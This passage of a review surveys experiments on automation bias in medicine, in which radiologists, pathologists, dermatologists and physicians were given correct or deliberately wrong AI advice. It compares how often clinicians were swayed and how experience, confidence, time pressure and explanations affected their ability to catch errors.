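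Specificity rose among the more experienced readers, from 70% to 79% in the middle group and from 88% to 94% in the top group. Neither rise was statistically significant, but both are in the same direction as the gain among Taib's screening readers, and the order of the rounds cannot explain them. Experienced readers can plausibly use such software to settle their own doubts even when some of its marks are wrong.

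False alarms would be common in routine use, even with a good system, because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one and that software detects 91.2% of those aneurysms with a specificity of 83.5%. The software would correctly flag about 18 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 162, so a person checking its alarms would have to reject most of them.

Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. In a hospital, a false alarm could therefore lead to another scan without changing the radiologist's mind. Many readers also assumed that commercial software must have high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the software missed an aneurysm, but that attitude would leave a reader vulnerable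 to the kind of error that did the most damage in the breast-screening study.

### Skin lesions with switched probabilities

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment in dermatology. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each of seven diagnoses for a pigmented skin lesion, ranging from an ordinary mole to melanoma. Participants diagnosed each image, saw the network's seven probabilities, and could then change their answer. Among the 302 participants, more than half of them certified dermatologists, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

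The researchers then tested what would happen if the network failed. In a further round with 155 participants, whenever the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they switched its probabilities so that it appeared to favour a wrong one chosen at random. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points over their own first answers with the network's real output, but lost 6.3 points with the altered output. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, their informal account of the work, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call it "a bit scary" that both novices and experts did worse with the faulty support than with none.

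All five experience groups were susceptible to wrong AI suggestions, from people with less than a year of experience examining skin with a dermatoscope (a magnifying lens with a light) to those with more than ten years. Only 14 participants were in the most experienced group, so the size of its loss in accuracy is uncertain. The participants were volunteers who signed up online, and the researchers designed the task as a game, which may have encouraged quicker answers than a clinic would.

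How participants used the network's real output helps explain why switched figures misled them. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always adopted the network's top choice, and they were more likely to do so if the network gave it a much higher probability than their own. They usually kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top choice only if the network ranked it second or third. Switching the figures gave a wrong diagnosis the high probability that had belonged to the right one, which made the errors particularly persuasive. A diagnosis chosen at random, however, may clash so obviously with the image that even a novice rejects it.

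Experts were less likely to be swayed by the AI when they were confident. The researchers treated an answer as confident if the participant gave it faster than their own average. In the 302-person experiment, experts who disagreed with the network's top choice changed their diagnosis 29.8% of the time when confident and 53.9% when not. The least experienced participants tended to accept contradictory advice even when confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not consult it at all, since they were usually right and gained nothing from it.

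*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports losses of similar size in a more recent radiography experiment. Participants gave an initial answer, then received the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The feedback improved students' accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.4 points on images that showed disease.

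### Why the effects range so widely

The table compares the four experiments with the clearest figures for the number of readers and the share of wrong advice. Cells with three figures list them from the least to the most experienced group. The share of wrong advice in the skin study is uncertain because the study's description could mean either two altered images per batch of 17 or two for each of the seven diagnoses in a batch of 29.

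| Study | Design | Readers | Share of wrong advice | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram categories | Simulated AI, no unaided reading | 27 | 12 of 40 mammograms (30%) | Accuracy with correct advice: 79.7%, 81.3%, 82.3% | 19.8%, 24.8%, 45.5% |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | Same readers six weeks apart, unaided first | 10 | 14 of 60 mammograms (23%) | Unaided sensitivity: 71% | 39% |
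| Taib and colleagues, false alarms | Same readers six weeks apart, unaided first | 10 | 14 of 60 mammograms (23%) | Unaided specificity: 21% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, brain scans | Same readers at least four weeks apart, order balanced | 9 | 10 of 20 scans (50%) | Flagged places rated certainly clear, unaided: 63%, 60%, 63% | 23%, 47%, 63% |
| Tschandl and colleagues, skin lesions | First answer, then AI | 155 | 2 of 17 images (12%) or 14 of 29 (48%) | Each participant's own first answers | Median change: −6.3 points |

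Much of the spread comes from the choice of comparison. Tschandl's participants gained 9.5 points from the network's real output and lost 6.3 from the altered output, so the two conditions were about 16 points apart. Only the 6.3 points are harm compared with working alone. Dratsch and colleagues' gaps, which run from 37 points for the most experienced radiologists to 60 for the least, are also between correct and wrong AI suggestions.

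The experiments also differ in when the expert sees the advice. The skin and radiography participants had already committed to an answer, and wrong advice lowered their scores by only a few points on average. Kim's readers were told to look at the software's marks before the scan, so they could not form their own view first. This may have made the trainees easier to sway, but it did not affect the most experienced readers, so timing can be only part of the explanation.

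What the image shows also affects how easily a reader can catch the AI's mistake. The boundaries between neighbouring BI-RADS categories are unclear, so a radiologist who sees a 3 suggested for what looks like a 2 can easily find a reason to agree. A harmless loop in an artery is easier to recognise for someone who has seen hundreds of them. When software misses a cancer, the reader has no suggestion to question and may never consider the spot.

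Small samples make these results noisy. Kim's experience groups had three readers each, so one unusually trusting trainee could change the result for a whole group. Even studies that planted errors in the same task got different results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment with heatmaps in which junior readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of manipulated cases before they saw the heatmaps. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong category about twice as often.

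Some kinds of imaging have no such experiments. The controlled evidence reviewed in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell experiment is also in pathology. Nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live ultrasound scan. Sonographers decide where to point the probe during the scan, so wrong advice could affect which images are available to check later.

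## Diagnoses and treatment decisions made with wrong AI advice

A radiologist can check an AI's suggestion against the image. Many other medical decisions rest on a patient's history, symptoms and test results. For such a case, a language model can give a diagnosis, reasons for it and a list of next steps. The doctor then has several claims to check instead of one, and may accept some and reject others.

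### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

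According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for their leading diagnosis, other plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and up to three next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

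Those averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points in the overall score and 29 points in the leading diagnosis. Scores also varied more in the group given flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, versus 19.7 in the other group), as we would expect if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

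Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors. The averages for the group offered wrong advice therefore include some physicians who never saw it, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

As in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice. It also shows less about training than its title might suggest, because physicians in both groups had taken the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the course prevented many errors or none. It does show that physicians can take a 20-hour course that includes practice in judging a model's output and still do substantially worse when that output is wrong. Courses like this one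 are an obvious way to meet the AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a hospital that relied on one as its main safeguard would be taking a large risk.

A follow-up trial suggests that other measures can help physicians who have already been trained in AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 such physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three. Those who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

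### Changing an answer for the better

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) measured how much doctors gain from revising their answers after mostly correct advice. They showed 50 US physicians an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor who described feeling oddly tired and short of breath after a morning walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got help from GPT-4 and could revise. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the last two they could ask the model anything.

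With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The researchers randomised only the choice of actor, to look for racial or gender bias. No group answered twice without the AI's help, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time.

Much of the gain came from the question about what to do with the patient. At first only 12% of the physicians chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% would have ordered a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week. With so few correct answers at the start, there was more room for good advice to raise accuracy than there would have been for bad advice to lower it.

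The model's answer to that question was unstable. The prepared response came from April 2023, and repeated queries up to August 2023 gave similar recommendations. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test when Goh and colleagues gave it the same prompts. That recommendation would usually have matched the physician's own mistake, leaving little reason to reconsider. A count of overturned correct judgements would miss this harm.

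Goh and colleagues caution that one case cannot represent medical practice. Their experiment also included too little wrong advice to show whether the same physicians could have resisted it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on that question because it reports both improvements and reversals in the same people.

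In one study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer to each question, with supporting passages from medical sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

Reversals made up about 3% of all decisions, but the model was wrong while the physician was right in only 48 decisions. Physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of those 48 (35%). The other six reversals happened on questions the model had answered correctly. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time.

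So the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, unlike Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. This may be partly because a physician with a wrong answer is probably less sure of it, and would give it up more readily whatever the AI recommended. Either way, the net gain depended on how rarely the model was wrong when the physician was right. At these rates, losses would exceed gains only if the model alone was wrong more than about 1.8 times as often as the physician alone. In this experiment, the model alone was wrong less than a third as often.

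### Learning from what happens to patients

Chanda and colleagues never told their participants whether the model had been right. A doctor in practice might do better over time by seeing which advice helped patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who identified themselves as physicians on a survey platform.

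The participants imagined treating a made-up disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients, one at a time, each with a label from an AI. The AI classed 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug's effectiveness did not differ between patients.

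In the first experiment, which had 105 participants, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. As a result, about ten more of the 30 patients in the low group went without an effective drug, and about five fewer recovered.

In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. At the end of each experiment, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment (70 minus 20) and 0 in the second.

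The table gives the numbers of patients that an average participant would have seen under each label, calculated from these treatment and recovery rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries, out of 30 | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 69.5 |
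| Useful drug, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 47.2 |

When participants followed the AI's labels with the useful drug, the results seemed to confirm the labels. About 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 in the other group, because more of the first group got the drug. A participant who compared only these totals would have concluded that the AI had sorted the patients well. To notice the mistake, the participant had to compare recovery among treated patients only, which was 70% in both groups. The information had been on the screen, but using it meant keeping separate counts over 60 patients.

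#### Why a useless drug looked effective

With the useless drug, total recoveries were the same in both groups, so the totals were no evidence for the labels, and something else must have misled the participants. Psychologists have found that people easily see cause and effect between two things that are both common, a mistake they call an illusion of causality. The average participant saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and get better, and could have mistaken each recovery for an effect of the drug.

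Participants could learn that the drug did nothing only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the label had discouraged them from leaving many "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A participant who left six untreated had about a one in four chance of seeing three or fewer of them recover, which would have made the drug look helpful. Those who treated all 30 had no untreated patients for comparison.

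Seeing too few untreated patients cannot fully explain the ratings. In the "low sensitivity" group, the average participant left 19 patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, yet rated the drug at 47. Participants who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher. This fits the idea that their treatment decisions shaped their beliefs, though people who believed in the drug would also have used it more.

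Some participants may have given high ratings because they rated how often patients recovered on the drug instead of how much the drug improved their chances. The average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. This would explain why a useless drug was rated highly, but not why ratings differed by about 20 points between the two labels, since treated patients did equally well under both.

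#### How far this applies to practising doctors

Participants knew nothing about the patients except the label, and the disease was unfamiliar to all of them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable here, because doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Participants were not told whether the system had been tested, and a warning that it was experimental might have made them pay more attention to the outcomes.

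The effect may not be specific to AI. These experiments had no comparison group that saw labels from a human expert, and none that worked without labels. An earlier version with members of the public gave similar results, although the researchers had not explicitly presented the classification as an AI's work. Opinions about AI mattered less than the researchers expected. In the first experiment, participants who considered the system more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more than the others.

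Even so, every decision in the task got an immediate and unambiguous result, whereas doctors in hospitals often get much less feedback. If software wrongly clears a patient and the doctor agrees, nobody orders the biopsy that would have exposed the mistake, and the disease may go undetected for years. Doctors can then come to trust a system more as they use it, without learning whether it deserves that trust.

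### Fluent paragraphs and bare categories

Vinas's participants saw a label of a few words and Dratsch's radiologists saw a number, whereas ChatGPT's recommendations in the Qazi trial came with an argument. An expert has more chances to catch an error in an argument, which may include a symptom the patient doesn't have or a conclusion that the test results contradict. But an argument also gives an unsure doctor ready-made reasons to agree, a danger NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

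The results so far don't suggest that AI advice written in paragraphs misleads experts more than advice given as a category. Accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice in Dratsch's experiment, and about 29 points lower for the leading diagnosis in the Qazi trial, assuming the errors didn't affect cases with correct advice. The comparison isn't conclusive because the radiologists saw every suggestion while the physicians could skip theirs, and because borderline mammogram categories may be harder to judge than written cases.

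Doctors can miss errors in fluent text. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, according to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained errors, and on average the physicians missed about two-thirds of them. Smooth writing may have hidden the errors, but sending the finished draft also took less effort than rewriting it, so a clumsy draft might have got through just as often.

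Adding an explanation to a diagnosis can also make doctors agree with it more. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found this with three experienced doctors, even though 5% to 30% of the model's outputs had potential errors. Agreeing more with correct diagnoses isn't a problem, so a rise in agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations made wrong diagnoses more convincing.

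*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a much larger experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026). Nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its advice in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

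Xu suggests that physicians can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation becomes part of the evidence. That is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. A plain-language explanation also gives reasons, and either the fluency or the reasons could have persuaded the laypeople. The radiology trial in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* has the same problem, because its explanation formats differed in content as well as wording.

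In Chanda's experiment, wrong advice persuaded some physicians even though the model wrote no argument for it. The model gave only the letter of a multiple-choice option, accompanied by passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who judged that at least one passage supported the model gave up their answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The passages were often on the right subject but didn't establish the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that this made wrong answers look as if someone had verified them.

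The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so they may have been persuaded by the answer first and then rated the passages more generously as a result.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of fluency. To do that, researchers would have to write up the same wrong diagnosis, with the same reasons, as both polished prose and rough notes, then randomly assign doctors to read one version. They would need to do the same with correct diagnoses, in case polish makes all advice more persuasive. The experiments' planted errors are also a milder test than prose that a model has written to mislead.

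## Which experts are most easily swayed, and when

Several experiments have found that the most experienced specialists resist wrong advice best. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This resistance could come from greater skill at the particular task or more confidence in one's own first answer, both of which usually come with years in practice. Seniority alone may therefore be a poor basis for a hospital to choose its checkers. Familiarity with AI is a separate factor, since a trainee may have more of it than a professor.

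### How far the pathologists moved

In their tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues recorded participants' years in practice and confidence. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician on a pathology staff. In both the unaided and aided rounds, they had only ten seconds per patch for 10 of the 20 patches. The AI was a working cell detector trained on one collection of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

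With the AI's help, the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. The results look less favourable at the 25% cutoff for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, the expert crossed the cutoff to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times, or in 7% of the aided judgements. The difference between 29 and 38 could be due to chance, but the AI clearly helped much less with this decision than the average error suggests.

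Some of the 38 reversals probably had little to do with the advice. In an ear-endoscopy experiment, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's recommendation, even though the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of those cases.

To estimate how much the advice counted, Rosbach's team fitted a statistical model to all 560 aided judgements. Leaving out an adjustment for each participant, it was:

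aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose a pathologist gave two patches the same unaided estimate, but the AI's figure was 10 points higher for one. The statistical model predicts that the pathologist's aided estimate would be about 4.4 points higher for that patch. The AI's figure therefore carried nearly as much weight as the pathologist's own unaided estimate.

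The 0.44 probably overstates the effect of the advice, because the two readings were two weeks apart and some of the movement would have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain away. Experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own.

### Time pressure

The ten-second countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. In separate models for the two conditions, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But the number of overturned correct judgements was the same in each condition, at 19 out of 280.

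There were so few reversals that the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points in their frequency. Reversals missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But the errors within each group of 19 varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points, so this difference could also be chance. The evidence for increased reliance is stronger because it draws on nearly all of the judgements.

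Relying more on the AI when short of time may be sensible. Experts with the AI and a ten-second limit were off by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 for the same experts with no AI and no time limit. A manager who saw these averages might reasonably decide to speed up the work. But accuracy would suffer on the patches where the AI was badly wrong, and a hurried expert has less time to notice them.

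Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. The countdown was also artificial. Pathologists usually hurry because they have many samples to get through, but they can still spend longer on a difficult one, which the countdown prevented. A long queue might also tire them in a way that ten images do not.

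### Years in practice

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with their 0-to-1 version of the weight of advice and sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). For someone with average confidence, predicted reliance is about 0.65 in the lowest band and 0.47 in the highest. Only two participants had under 5 years' experience, so the estimate for beginners depends heavily on the assumption that every step has the same effect.

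This measure covers both right and wrong advice. A senior pathologist who gives every suggestion less weight will make smaller errors when the AI is wrong and larger ones when it is right. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced people may underuse accurate advice. To show that experience makes someone a better checker, researchers would have to find that it reduces reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice.

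The ear-endoscopy experiment gives some idea of whether senior doctors are right to reject AI advice when they do so. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its recommendation in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. The professors rejected advice more often than the senior residents, with no sign of better judgement about when to do so. They were more discerning than the junior residents, though all these numbers are small.

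In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group, 140 radiologists working on 15 chest X-ray tasks, and looked for traits that predicted who gained from AI. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools were not reliable predictors. Radiologists who performed worse on their own did not consistently gain more either.

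This does not necessarily contradict the pathology and mammography results, because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured how much AI changed a radiologist's overall performance, including on cases where its output was right. If senior radiologists give all advice less weight, they lose some of the benefit of good advice and avoid some of the harm of bad advice, so their overall gain could be about the same as a junior colleague's. Experience could then predict resistance to wrong advice while predicting almost nothing about who gains from the tool. A hospital choosing people to catch errors needs to know how well they resist wrong advice, which an average gain does not measure.

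### Skill at the task

A doctor with 20 years of practice may still have little training in a particular task. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant received eight X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two, which the researchers varied at random.

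Radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and the other doctors' was about 38 points lower. Given two cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of radiologists diagnosed both correctly and 28% got both wrong, compared with 17% and 42% of the other doctors. The rest got one right, so radiologists diagnosed about 50% of these cases correctly and the other doctors about 38%.

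Radiologists therefore did better with both bad and good advice, by a similar margin. Their skill did not make their accuracy depend less on whether the advice was right. Nobody in the experiment worked without advice, so the 40 points also include the help from good advice.

The radiologists did notice a problem, rating the quality of inaccurate advice about a full point lower than that of accurate advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Many radiologists evidently thought less of the inaccurate advice but still gave the wrong diagnosis. A checker may have doubts that the recorded decision doesn't show, so a system that records only approvals and rejections loses useful information.

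Experts in the same specialty also read some images better than others. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the disease was in a well-known blind spot, either behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. On another X-ray, both groups did fairly well regardless of the advice. A good overall record does little to protect a checker on a case where they tend to look in the wrong place, and advice that nothing is there gives them no reason to look again.

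### Confidence before and after the advice

Experts may be harder to sway when they are sure of an answer. Tschandl and colleagues found that skin-lesion experts were much less likely to change a diagnosis they had given quickly, and speed may reflect confidence. Rosbach and colleagues asked experts to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and found a weaker relationship. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with a reliance score 0.03 lower, a borderline statistically significant result, so the predicted difference between the least and most confident answers is only about 0.12.

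This kind of confidence helps only when the expert is also accurate. A pathologist who is confidently wrong will also give too little weight to a correct suggestion. Studies that measure only resistance to bad advice will make such a pathologist look like an excellent checker.

Confidence after seeing the advice showed the opposite pattern. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 unaided to 3.64 with the AI, and each extra point of confidence in an aided estimate was associated with a reliance score 0.08 higher. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may align their answers with it more. The effect could just as well run the other way, with people feeling surer because their estimate is close to the AI's.

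A supervisor should not take a confident sign-off as evidence that the checker worked independently, though it may still be some evidence that the answer is right. Doctors in the chest X-ray experiment were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, and Gaube and colleagues note that they often relied on inaccurate advice while feeling less sure of it. An organisation could use low confidence to decide which cases need another reader, but it would miss errors that the advice had made convincing.

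### Familiarity with AI and attitudes towards it

There is little evidence that understanding how AI systems fail helps experts catch more of their failures. In Yu and colleagues' study, familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Physicians in the Qazi trial were still swayed by flawed recommendations despite their training. One of those recommendations cited a muscle test that was not in the case, according to *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026).

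Familiarity with a particular system's mistakes may matter more than general knowledge. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment that used the same materials but gave only correct advice. On comparable cases, participants in the original experiment, who also saw wrong advice, rated correct AI advice lower than participants in the follow-up did. Seeing errors may have made them more critical of all the supposed AI's advice. The groups were in separate studies, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

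The result for attitudes was clearer in the large annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. People who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

The participants were not specialists, and attitudes have predicted doctors' behavior less well. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study did not follow the AI's labels measurably more when they considered the system reliable. Gaube and colleagues measured several individual traits, and none significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. When deciding whether to accept a suggestion, an annotator with no expertise has little to go on except a general opinion of AI, while a doctor can also look at the X-ray.

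The annotation experiment's other main finding was that people correct less when a correction takes extra effort, and this may carry over to specialists more easily. In many medical systems, approving a draft takes one click, while changing it means writing a new one. A hospital can change this setup for every checker at once, but it can do little about their opinions of AI.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

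Suspicion of machines will not help much if people go along with any plausible suggestion. To test this, Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by human experts, but told some that it all came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses or to those of the other participants.

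*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a more recent randomised study with a similar result. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they thought the advice came from. Similar adoption rates are reassuring if the advice is good, but they do not show whether the physicians could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

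Some comparisons have found that doctors respond differently to AI advice and human advice. In the chest X-ray follow-up, where all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when the label said AI, which suggests that they make more use of good advice when they think it comes from a machine. In the breast-screening study of second readers, a wrong first opinion did less damage when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, which suggests that doctors are better at resisting a machine's bad advice. Neither result suggests that doctors are especially gullible about machines.

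Experts therefore seem to be swayed mostly by advice in general, whether it comes from AI or a person. In practice, though, AI advice still differs from a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and the two can then discuss it. Software often displays its answer before the doctor has formed a view, and it does so on every case. An experiment that changes only the label on the advice keeps these conditions the same, so it cannot measure how much more influence AI gains from the way it is used.

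### What can be predicted about one checker

Radiologists as a group will probably catch more wrong advice on chest X-rays than emergency doctors will, and senior readers as a group will probably catch more than trainees. These averages are a much weaker guide to how one person will do. More than a quarter of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment misjudged both cases that came with wrong advice, while about a sixth of the less specialised doctors got both right.

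An ordinary performance record will not identify the experts at risk of following wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that many doctors with fairly high overall accuracy had followed every wrong suggestion. Six of the eight suggestions in that experiment were accurate, so a doctor who copied all of them would have scored 75%. A doctor who did the same with a more accurate system would score higher.

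Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that this is a lasting trait. Suppose every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each wrong suggestion. By luck alone, 25% would resist neither, 50% would resist one and 25% would resist both. The actual figures were 28%, 44% and 28%. Slightly more radiologists fell at the extremes than chance alone would produce, so there may be some real differences between them, but most of the variation could be chance. This may also be why none of the measured traits predicted susceptibility.

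An organisation would have to test a person on many more errors to learn how well that person resists wrong advice. If a checker's true catch rate is 50%, a test with two planted errors gives an estimate with a standard error of 35 percentage points. With 20 planted errors the standard error is 11 points, and with 100 it is 5. The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones the system makes, because a radiologist who spots every false nodule may still miss an abnormality behind the heart.

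## Whether explanations help experts reject wrong advice

A hospital can change what its software displays more easily than it can find checkers who resist wrong advice. One common proposal is to have the software explain its answers. If bad reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, an expert who sees the reasoning should notice the flaw and reject the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

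Explanations work as a safeguard only if they raise the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker rejects or corrects. Many studies measure other effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, for example, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. More trust is useful if doctors have been rejecting good advice, but it doesn't help them catch errors.

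Average accuracy can also be misleading, because it can rise while experts reject fewer wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and experts accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, they accept 81 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Accuracy will probably rise, but the share of wrong answers they reject falls from 50% to 40%.

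### Regions, examples and written reasons

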